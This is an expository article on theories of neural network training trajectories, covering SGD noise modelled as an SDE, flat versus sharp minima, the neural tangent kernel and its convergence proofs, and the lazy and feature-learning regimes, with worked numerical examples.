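# Theories of neural network training trajectories: the neural tangent kernel and heavy-tailed gradient noise

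## What is a training trajectory, and what would a theory of it explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them so that the outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The training trajectory is the sequence of weight vectors that the network passes through. With two weights, it would be a path on a plane. Some current models have hundreds of billions of weights, so the path runs through a space with that many dimensions.

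Engineers know the exact rule for each training step, but they mostly cannot predict where a long run of steps will lead. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced in 2018, and the theory of heavy-tailed gradient noise, which took shape in 2019, are two attempts to do so. Both build on a few older ideas about optimisation, randomness and curvature.

### Loss, gradient and batch

A small network with one hidden layer is enough to fix the terms. For an input $x$ that is a single number, it computes

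$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units multiplies the input by a weight $w_j$, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and passes the result to the output through a second weight $a_j$. The width of the layer is $m$. Deep networks stack many such layers, and $\theta$ denotes the vector of all their weights.

The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on its training examples. It is the average over those examples of some error, for instance half the squared difference between output and correct answer. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

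$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is the factor that multiplies the gradient in each update.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every update is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample instead, a batch of $S$ examples; Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 as the usual range at that time. The batch gradient is right on average and wrong on any particular draw. Writing $\xi_k$ for the error splits the update into two parts:

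$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k \;-\; \eta \nabla L(\theta_k) \;-\; \eta\, \xi_k .$$

The middle term is the drift, the step that full gradient descent would have taken. The last term is the noise. In it, the gradient noise $\xi_k$ is the batch gradient minus the gradient on the whole training set, at the same weights. The variance of $\xi_k$ is proportional to $1/S$.

A model with one weight and two training examples illustrates the effect of the noise. Suppose the losses on the two examples are $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, so the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$. With a batch size of one, the gradient is either $\theta-1$ or $\theta-3$, while the full gradient is $\theta-2$, so the noise is always $+1$ or $-1$. Because the noise remains at $\theta = 2$, where the full gradient is zero, SGD with a constant learning rate never settles there. The weight eventually fluctuates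 around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.23 at $\eta = 0.1$ and about 0.07 at $\eta = 0.01$.

Practitioners mostly use refinements of this rule, such as Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately, but the theories start from the plain version.

### From steps to a continuous path

Calculus handles smooth motion better than it handles steps, so theorists usually let the learning rate shrink towards zero while taking correspondingly more steps. If $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ count as an amount of time $t = k\eta$, the limit is a differential equation known as gradient flow:

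$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

The weights move continuously in the direction of steepest descent, with no randomness left. In the one-weight example, the solution is $\theta(t) = 2 + (\theta_0 - 2)e^{-t}$, which approaches 2 smoothly from any starting point $\theta_0$.

Keeping the noise takes a little more work. In one unit of time SGD takes $1/\eta$ steps. Each contributes noise with covariance $\eta^2 C/S$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single random example. Covariances of independent draws add, so the total over a unit of time is $\eta C/S$. A continuous path with the same drift and the same accumulated noise obeys the stochastic differential equation (SDE) that Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give as the standard model:

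$$d\theta_t = -\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt + B(\theta_t)\,dW_t, \qquad \text{where } B B^{\top} = \frac{\eta\, C}{S}.$$

Over a short time $dt$, the first term moves the weights downhill. In the second, $dW_t$ is a tiny random push from Brownian motion, which is jittery but continuous. The matrix $B(\theta_t)$ makes the push strong in directions where the gradient varies a lot between examples and weak where it varies little, and it changes as the weights move. The condition on the right gives the push the covariance $\eta C/S$ per unit of time, as derived above. The ratio $\eta/S$ sets the overall strength, which is why there are rules for changing the learning rate and batch size together. For the one-weight example at $\eta = 0.1$, the equation predicts a long-run variance of 0.05, and the true value for the discrete update is 0.053.

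The central limit theorem is the justification for modeling gradient noise as Brownian motion. A batch gradient is an average of $S$ example gradients. The average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately Gaussian, whatever the shape of that distribution, so the gradient noise should be approximately Gaussian for a reasonably large batch. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, list this as an assumption, alongside three others: that the noise covariance is roughly constant, that the steps are small, and that the loss near the minimum is quadratic. They expect all four to hold roughly once training is near a minimum, and often to fail in the early search phase. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) also assumes Gaussian noise, though it notes that SGD does not exactly meet the theorem's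 conditions.

Formal proofs that SGD stays close to the SDE also require learning rates far smaller than anyone uses. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, tested the approximation at ordinary learning rates. They mixed the gradients of two batches so that the average stayed the same and the covariance grew by a chosen factor, and divided the learning rate by that factor. As the factor grows, the procedure provably approaches the SDE. On image tasks in standard settings, test accuracy stayed the same throughout. This is decent evidence that the SDE predicts the trained network's accuracy, but weaker evidence that it describes the path, since two different paths can end in equally accurate networks. The paper also shows that the approximation must break down for a common class of networks when the learning rate is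 too large.

### Curvature: flat and sharp minima

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes nearby. Take a loss with two weights,

$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \tfrac12\left(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2\right).$$

This is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at zero. The Hessian is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, the curvatures across and along the valley. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is 100 here. Moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 across the valley but by only 0.005 along it.

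Curvature also governs the speed and stability of gradient descent. Each update multiplies $\theta_1$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $\theta_2$ by $1 - \eta$. At $\eta = 0.015$, $\theta_1$ flips sign and halves in size at every step, so it falls below a hundredth of its starting value in seven steps. $\theta_2$ takes about 305 steps to shrink as much. A higher learning rate would shrink $\theta_2$ faster, but above $\eta = 0.02$, $\theta_1$ overshoots by more at each step and diverges. This limit is 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest curvature (here 100). When real networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise until the learning rate is at about this limit, and then stay near that level.

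A minimum is flat if the loss changes slowly in a fairly large neighbourhood around it, and sharp if the loss climbs quickly. The distinction matters to the study of training paths because of an old conjecture that networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on examples they have not seen. The usual argument is that weights at a flat minimum can be slightly off without raising the loss much, so they take less information to specify, and networks with simpler descriptions tend to generalise better.

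Keskar and colleagues gave the conjecture its best-known experimental support. They trained each of six networks twice, with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. On the deeper of two networks trained on the CIFAR-100 image set, the small-batch version classified 63.1% of test images correctly and the large-batch version 57.8%, although both fitted the training data almost perfectly. Their sharpness measure, the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the solution, was about 13 for small batches and 422 for large ones. They attributed the difference to gradient noise, which they argued pushes the weights out of sharp minima and lets them stay in flat ones. Much of the later interest in the exact form of the noise comes from this idea.

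### Parameter space and function space

Parameter space is the space of all weight settings, and function space is the space of all input-output functions that the network can compute. Many points in parameter space can map to the same point in function space. For example, in a network with a single hidden unit, $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$, the settings $w = 2, a = 3$ and $w = 1, a = 6$ are different points in parameter space. Both compute $6\max(0, x)$, so they are the same point in function space.

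Halving $w$ and doubling $a$ is one example of a rescaling that works for any ReLU unit. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other changes of weights that leave the network's function unchanged. The simplest is swapping two hidden units along with their weights. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function.

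Because of this redundancy, minima that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Suppose the one-unit network has a single training example, input 1 with correct output 6, and the loss is $\tfrac12(aw - 6)^2$. Every positive pair with $aw = 6$ is a minimum with zero loss, and the sharpness there is $a^2 + w^2$. This is 13 at $w=2, a=3$, 37 at $w=1, a=6$, and about 3,600 at $w = 0.1, a = 60$. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any output. Sharpness measured that way therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises.

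Researchers responded with measures that rescaling does not affect. Some of these restored the link between flatness and generalisation, but it has not held up as a general rule. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained several standard image classifiers with and without common aids to generalisation, including an optimiser built to seek flat minima. The networks trained with these aids often ended at sharper minima, by measures chosen to withstand rescaling, and still did better on new images.

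A theory that could follow the network's outputs directly, in function space, would also have a simpler loss surface to work with. Squared error is a bowl with a single minimum as a function of the output, but not as a function of the weights. For example, the settings $(w, a) = (1, 6)$ and $(6, 1)$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint, $(3.5, 3.5)$, outputs 12.25 when the correct answer is 6.

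### Kernels

A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. Formally, it is an inner product between two lists of features, one computed from each input. The simplest kernel multiplies the inputs' matching coordinates and adds up the results. Another common kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and decays towards 0 as they move apart.

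Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x, x_i)$. Solving one system of linear equations gives the coefficients $c_i$ that make the predictions match the training answers, either exactly or approximately, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The similarity measure $k$ is fixed beforehand, so the method fits only the coefficients to the data and cannot learn a better similarity measure.

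### What a theory of the path might predict

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, data, loss and update rule of a deep learning system are all written down, and that anyone running the training can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty of explaining training to the number of interacting parts, and consider a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems all but hopeless, so a useful theory would have to answer coarser questions.

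One question is whether training converges, and how fast. For a quadratic loss, the curvatures determine both, as in the narrow valley above. For a real network, the Hessian changes along the path, so knowing it at the start is not enough to answer either question.

A theory should also explain which solution training reaches. Large networks usually have a huge number of weight settings that fit the training data equally well, and these can behave differently on new data. The one-unit network has a curve of minima, $aw = 6$. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - w^2$ constant, so the starting weights determine which minimum it reaches. Starting from $w = 1, a = 1$, training ends at $w = a \approx 2.45$, with sharpness 12. Starting from $w = 1, a = 4$, it ends near $w = 1.45, a = 4.14$, with sharpness about 19. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in much larger networks, where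 the noise of SGD weakly breaks them. How much that noise affects the final result is in dispute. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, cite work in which noise steers simple networks towards sparser solutions. They also cite experiments in which networks trained with high noise and then low noise reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

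The remaining, practical question is what changes when an engineer alters the learning rate, the batch size or the width. Tuning these by trial and error costs money, and a theory that predicted even the direction of each effect would save some of it.

The NTK simplifies the drift term in the SGD update, while the heavy-tailed account changes only the noise. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot and Gabriel (2018) described training in function space instead of parameter space. They proved that, for squared error and in the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs follow a linear differential equation governed by a fixed kernel. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) argued that gradient noise in deep learning may not have the finite variance that the central limit theorem requires, and they replaced Brownian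 motion with a random process that can jump.

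## What path does the neural tangent kernel predict?

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples. If a network has a billion weights and a thousand training examples, with one output each, training moves the weights through a billion dimensions but the outputs through only a thousand. Squared error is a simple bowl in the space of outputs, so the difficulty lies in the map from weights to outputs, as Zhao explains in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Jacot and Gabriel found the equation that governs how the outputs change during training.

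### The equation for the outputs

Suppose there are $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The residual $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ is the error on example $i$, and the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. (Using the average instead of the sum would divide all the speeds below by $n$.) Under gradient flow the weights then move as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\, \nabla f(x_j),$$

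where $\nabla f(x_j)$ is the vector of slopes of the output at $x_j$ with respect to each weight. Each example pushes the weights in the direction that corrects its own error, with a strength proportional to that error.

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate $\nabla f(x) \cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first equation gives

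$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x, x_j)\, r_j, \qquad \text{where } K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is an inner product of features, and the features of an input are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. When $K(x, x')$ is large, a small gradient step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$.

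At the training inputs themselves, the kernel values form an $n \times n$ matrix, which also goes by the name $K$. The correct answers do not change, so each residual changes at the same rate as its output:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -K r.$$

This equation is exact for a network of any width, provided that training follows gradient flow on squared error. It is not enough to predict the path of the output, however, because $K$ depends on the weights, which change during training. In the one-unit network from the previous section, with its single training example, the slopes of the output $aw$ with respect to $a$ and $w$ are $w$ and $a$, so $K = a^2 + w^2$. Starting from $a = w = 1$, the kernel is 2. By the time the output reaches the correct answer, 6, the kernel is 12, so the error shrinks six times as fast, relative to its size, at the end of training as at the start.

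*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026), written for physicists, lists three properties that make the kernel look unusable: it is a sum over every weight in the network, it changes during training, and it is random because the starting weights are random. All three problems go away as the network gets wider.

### Why the kernel freezes as the network gets wider

Consider a layer of $m$ units with an extra factor in front:

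$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j x).$$

If the starting weights are random with mean zero, a sum of $m$ such terms has a typical size of $\sqrt{m}$, so the factor keeps the starting output about the same size at every width. Most software leaves out the factor and starts from smaller weights instead. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that the two versions train identically apart from a width-dependent factor in each layer's learning rate.

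The kernel of this network is an average of $m$ independent random contributions, one per unit, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as $m$ grows. Jacot and Gabriel proved the same for fully connected networks of any depth, and showed that the limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, so it can be computed without building a network.

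The kernel also has to stay constant during training. Suppose the network above is trained on the same single example, with input 1 and answer 6, and every $w_j$ starts at 1, half of the $a_j$ at $+1$ and the other half at $-1$. The output then starts at 0 and the kernel at 2, whatever the width. In the exact solution of gradient flow, the weights of the positive units grow by a common factor, those of the negative units shrink by the same factor, and the kernel ends at $2\sqrt{1 + 36/m}$.

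| Width $m$ | Largest change in any weight | Distance moved by the whole weight vector | Kernel at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.89 | 8.72 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 4.12 | 2.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 4.24 | 2.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 4.24 | 2.00004 |

At a width of 10,000, each weight moves by about 0.03, which changes each unit's product $a_j w_j$ by about 0.06. The 10,000 changes all push the output in the same direction and add up to 600, and dividing by $\sqrt{m} = 100$ gives the required 6. The total distance the weights travel hardly depends on the width, so when there are more weights, each one moves less, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The kernel changes even less, by an amount proportional to $1/m$, because the contributions from the growing positive units and the shrinking negative units nearly cancel.

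The blog post *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives a rule of thumb, for more general models, for how much the gradient $\nabla f$ changes relative to its size as the weights move far enough to fit the data. This relative change is roughly the starting error times the size of the second derivatives of $f$, divided by the squared length of the gradient. For a smooth network with one hidden layer, the second derivatives stay about the same size as the width $m$ grows, while the squared length of the gradient grows in proportion to $m$. The relative change in the gradient therefore falls as $1/m$.

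If the slopes do not change, the network is equal to its own tangent approximation at the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input $x$. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little during training that the kernel stays nearly fixed. Jacot and Gabriel proved that the kernel stays constant over a finite stretch of training when the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Lee and colleagues let all the layers widen together and covered the whole of training. For squared error and a learning rate below a threshold, they proved that the outputs of the network and its tangent approximation always differ by at most order $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$.

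Their measurements fit the theory. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps at a range of widths. The relative change in the weights fell as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ in the first and last layers and as $1/\text{width}$ in the middle layers. The kernel's change fell at a rate closer to $1/\text{width}$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ that the proof guarantees. They also trained an image classifier with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using small batches and momentum, and it behaved very similarly to its tangent approximation. But the gap between the two grew with the number of training examples, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it could become much larger late in training. These results are also for learning rates small enough that gradient flow is a good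 approximation.

### Solving the frozen case

With $K$ fixed, the linear equation $dr/dt = -Kr$ has the solution $r(t) = e^{-Kt} r(0)$. The matrix $K$ is symmetric, so it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of errors across the training examples. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, independently of the errors along the other eigenvectors. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies that part of the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step.

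Two training examples are enough to see the effect. Suppose that

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the two inputs are almost the same as far as the kernel is concerned. One eigenvector is $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 10, and it represents an error shared by both examples. The other is $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.1, and it represents an error in the difference between them. Let the correct answers be 3 and 1, the starting outputs 0, and the learning rate 0.1.

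Each step multiplies the shared error by $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$, so the first step removes it. The outputs are then 2.01 and 1.99, which have the correct average but are nearly equal. Each step multiplies the error in the difference by 0.99. After 100 steps the outputs are 2.63 and 1.37, and this error takes about 458 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value.

Raising the learning rate does not help much because, as in the narrow valley, the shared error grows without limit at rates above 0.2, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The threshold in Lee and colleagues' theorem is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, or 0.198 here. Close to that value, the difference still takes about 230 steps. The number of steps depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which is often far larger than 100 with thousands of examples.

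The frozen kernel also gives the path of the weights. They move only along combinations of the $n$ starting gradients $\nabla f_0(x_i)$, so the trajectory stays within at most $n$ dimensions however many weights there are. To correct an error pattern, the weights travel a distance equal to the size of the error divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. In the two-example case, this distance is 0.89 for the shared error and 4.47 for the difference, in perpendicular directions. The path is almost an L shape, with one long step along the short arm and then hundreds of small, shrinking steps along the long one. Gradient flow ends at the weight setting closest to the start among all those at which the tangent approximation fits the training data.

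### The end point is kernel regression

The equation for $df(x)/dt$ holds for new inputs too. Adding up the changes over an infinitely long training run gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad c = K^{-1}\big(y - f_0\big),$$

where $y$ and $f_0$ in the formula for $c$ are the vectors of correct answers and starting outputs on the training set. This is kernel regression on whatever the starting network got wrong. An engineer using kernel regression normally picks the kernel by hand. Here the architecture determines it.

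The random starting function $f_0$ has no effect on the final outputs for the training examples, which equal the correct answers, but it leaves some randomness at other inputs. Averaged over many random starts, the prediction is $\sum_i c_i K(x, x_i)$ with $c = K^{-1}y$, which Halverson describes as the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks after infinitely long training. Computing it requires inverting one $n \times n$ matrix. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 from different starts, and the mean and spread of their outputs followed the formulas throughout training. They also showed that the spread generally does not match what Bayesian inference would give, so it is not a proper measure of uncertainty.

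### What the network learns first

When the kernel is frozen, the order of learning is fixed before training starts. After $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the network has mostly learned the error patterns whose eigenvalues are well above $1/(\eta k)$ and has barely begun to learn those well below it.

Jacot and Gabriel used a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel on 512 images of handwritten digits. Its three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern for the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across images, so the network corrects its average output first, about 42 times as fast as it corrects the next pattern. They then set a target that differed from the starting function only along the second pattern. The theory predicts that the function moves in a straight line towards this target. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all strayed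 from the line, but the wider ones strayed less. The narrower networks also converged faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grew during training.

Jacot and Gabriel saw this ordering as a reason for early stopping, which means ending training before the training error reaches zero. Patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. For one common kernel, which decays with the distance between inputs, these patterns oscillate quickly. Stopping early keeps only the smooth, large-scale part of the answer.

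In the two-example case, suppose a new input has kernel values of 4.8 and 4.4 with the training inputs whose answers are 3 and 1. The network outputs 1.88 for it after one step of training, about 4.4 after 100 steps, and 5.84 at the end, which is well outside the range of the training answers. The final coefficients are 10.2 and −9.8, so the network is extrapolating from a small difference between two nearly identical inputs. If the gap between the answers 3 and 1 comes from a labelling mistake, training to the end magnifies the mistake and early stopping avoids this. If the gap is real, early stopping keeps the network from fully learning it. The kernel determines how long each pattern takes to learn, but it can't be used to tell which patterns are noise.

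### Why the training error reaches zero

The argument so far assumes a frozen kernel, but a finite network's kernel changes during training. If its smallest eigenvalue fell to zero, some error pattern might never go away. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, ruled this out for a wide enough network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their setting, the inputs have length 1, the output weights are fixed at random values of $+1$ or $-1$, and gradient flow trains only the hidden weights. (They extended the result to training both layers, and to gradient descent with a small constant learning rate.) When only the hidden weights are trained, the kernel entry for two training inputs is their inner product times the share of hidden units that are active on both.

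The average of this kernel over all random starts is a fixed matrix, and $\lambda_0$ denotes its smallest eigenvalue. The proof has four parts.

1. At the start, the kernel is close to its average. Each entry is an average over $m$ independent units, so a standard probability bound applies. If $m$ is at least of order $n^2/\lambda_0^2$, up to a logarithm, the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel is very likely at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$.

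2. The average kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue, provided that no two inputs are parallel. Seen as a function of a unit's weights, the gradient for a given input jumps where that unit switches on or off. Non-parallel inputs have their jumps in different places, so no combination of the other gradients can cancel the jump of any one of them. The gradients are therefore linearly independent, which means that every error pattern is correctable.

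3. Small movement keeps the kernel stable. The kernel depends on the hidden weights only through which units are active on which inputs. If no unit's weight vector moves further than a distance $R$, a unit can switch only if it started within $R$ of its switching point, and few units do. With $R$ of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$.

4. A stable kernel keeps movement small. While the smallest eigenvalue is above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$. Each unit's speed is at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the size of the error, so the speeds die away exponentially too. The total distance that any unit can travel is of order $\sqrt{n}\,\lVert r(0)\rVert / (\sqrt{m}\,\lambda_0)$, where $\lVert r(0) \rVert$ is the size of the starting error.

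Stability assumes small movement, and small movement assumes stability. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity by considering the first time a unit reaches a distance $R$ from its start. They choose $m$ large enough that the distance in part 4 is strictly smaller than $R$, and suppose that such a time exists. Until then every unit was within $R$, so the kernel was stable and part 4 applies. But part 4 limits the unit's movement to less than $R$, which is a contradiction. Because the weights move continuously, no unit can get past $R$ without reaching it first, so every unit stays within $R$.

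The required width comes from making the distance in part 4 smaller than $R$. The number of units must be of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, with a further factor for the allowed probability of failure. Du and colleagues also ran experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, for which $n^6$ is $10^{18}$, and no computer could hold a network that large. In the far smaller networks they trained, wider networks still converged faster, had fewer switching units and moved their weights less. The theorem holds even when the labels are meaningless, so it explains how training fits the data but not why the trained network would work on new data.

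### A machine-checked proof and the width it requires

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, published a proof of this kind of theorem written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of $p$ units and trains both layers by gradient flow on squared error. It says that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random start, the path of the weights exists, is unique, and satisfies

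$$\lVert r(t) \rVert^2 \le \lVert y \rVert^2\, e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}.$$

The theorem assumes that the activation function is smooth and bounded, with a bounded slope that does not change too abruptly. Zhu proved in Lean that tanh, an S-shaped function, meets these conditions, while ReLU does not. The units start in pairs that are identical except for output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, so the starting output is exactly zero, as in the example with the table above. The biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, stay fixed during training. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the average kernel must also be positive. The Lean proof assumes this condition, which does not always hold. If every unit of a tanh network starts with zero weights and biases, the average kernel is the matrix of inner products between inputs, which has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more examples than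 input dimensions.

Writing the proof in Lean exposed steps that informal proofs tend to skip. Zhu had to prove that the path exists and write out the first-moment argument in full. In the version first submitted for review, Zhu still assumed the bound on each unit's movement.

The proof also gives explicit constants, so we can calculate how wide a network has to be. Zhu did this for tanh networks with small sets of random inputs, estimating $\lambda_0$ numerically and allowing a 1% chance of failure.

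| Training examples | Units needed for the starting kernel to be near its average | Units needed for the kernel to stay stable during training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $1.8$ to $2.7 \times 10^8$ | $2.5$ to $5.4 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 32 | $3.9$ to $9.0 \times 10^8$ | $1.0$ to $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

For 16 training examples, the smallest of these networks has thousands of times more hidden units than a trillion-weight model has weights.

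Stability during training is by far the more expensive requirement. For tanh, inputs of length 1 and answers of typical size 1, the condition in Zhu's theorem works out to

$$p > \left(\frac{672\, n^2}{\lambda_0^2}\right)^2.$$

With $n = 16$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.05$, about the size that Zhu estimated, the constant contributes a factor of about 450,000, the examples 65,536 and the small eigenvalue 160,000, for a product of about $5 \times 10^{15}$. One factor of $1/\lambda_0$ inside the bracket arises because a smaller eigenvalue slows training, which gives the weights longer to move. The other arises because, with a smaller eigenvalue, the kernel can change less before the eigenvalue could reach zero. One factor of $n$ comes from the bound on how far each unit moves, and the other from the possibility that changes in all the entries of the kernel reinforce each other. The bracket is squared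 because the bound on each unit's movement falls only as $1/\sqrt{p}$, so halving it takes four times as many units.

All of these are worst-case estimates. The proof allows for every unit moving as far as it could and every movement pushing the kernel the same way. In the example with paired units, the changes nearly cancelled, and the kernel's change fell as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Lee and colleagues measured a rate close to $1/m$ in deeper networks. A proof that used this cancellation would probably need far fewer units, though how many fewer is unclear. Zhu tightened the bound for the starting kernel by a numerically estimated factor of 36 to 121 at a fixed tolerance, but this does not help with stability, which is the bottleneck.

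The width in the theorem is a sufficient condition. Any network that wide will fit its training data, and its error will shrink at least as fast as the formula predicts. The theorem doesn't cover narrower networks, but they may converge just as well, and Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that many do. The theorem also doesn't explain why ordinary networks reach a low training error, because they are too narrow for it to apply. They might succeed for a different reason, such as changes in their kernels that speed up learning. Zhu similarly describes the result as narrow in practical reach but valuable as a verified foundation for later proofs.

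## How far do real networks depart from a fixed kernel?

For an input of 1, the one-unit network from the previous section, with its weights now written as $a$ and $b$, has output $f = ab$ and kernel $a^2 + b^2$. If the weights start equal, gradient flow keeps them equal, so the kernel is always $2f$. Training that raises the output from 0.01 to 1 therefore increases the kernel 100-fold, from 0.02 to 2, while training that raises the output from 100 to 101 increases the kernel by 1%, from 200 to 202.

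A frozen kernel describes the run from 100 to 101 almost perfectly. For the run from 0.01 to 1, it predicts that the output takes 34 units of time to reach 0.5, but the output actually takes 2.3 because the kernel grows during training.

The run from 100 to 101 is in the lazy regime, since each weight only goes from 10 to 10.05. In the run from 0.01 to 1, each weight grows tenfold. Larger networks that leave the lazy regime can show feature learning, meaning their internal representations of the data change substantially. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that the activations of the hidden units (their outputs for a given input) must at least change from their starting values.

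### Output scale matters as well as width

Widening the network, as in the previous section, is one way to reach the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who introduced the word "lazy" in 2019, showed that multiplying the network's output by a large constant has a similar effect at a fixed width. With a large multiplier, tiny weight changes can correct the output, so the slopes hardly change.

We can calculate the kernel's growth exactly for the network of paired units from the previous section. It has $m$ hidden units, and its output starts at 0 and has to reach 6. Suppose we replace the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ in front of the sum with $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the output multiplier. By the time the network fits its example, the kernel has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 36/\alpha^2}$, whatever the width.

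| Output multiplier $\alpha$ | Weights of the growing units at the end (start: 1) | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 60-fold |
| 1 | 3.48 | 6.08-fold |
| 10 | 1.33 | 17% |
| 30 | 1.10 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.2% |

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach that shows the same switch in a less artificial network. The network has 200 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs, and it is trained to match a "teacher" network with three hidden units. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units' weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions, so the structure of the task is visible in the trained weights. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still falls, but the weight vectors barely move and show no visible trace of the teacher's directions.

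### Two infinite-width limits

The multiplier also determines whether the kernel still changes during training as the width goes to infinity. If $\alpha = \sqrt{m}$, the factor in front of the sum is $1/\sqrt{m}$, as in the previous section, and the kernel becomes fixed in the limit. If $\alpha$ stays at 1, the factor is $1/m$, and the kernel grows 6.08-fold at widths of both 100 and one million.

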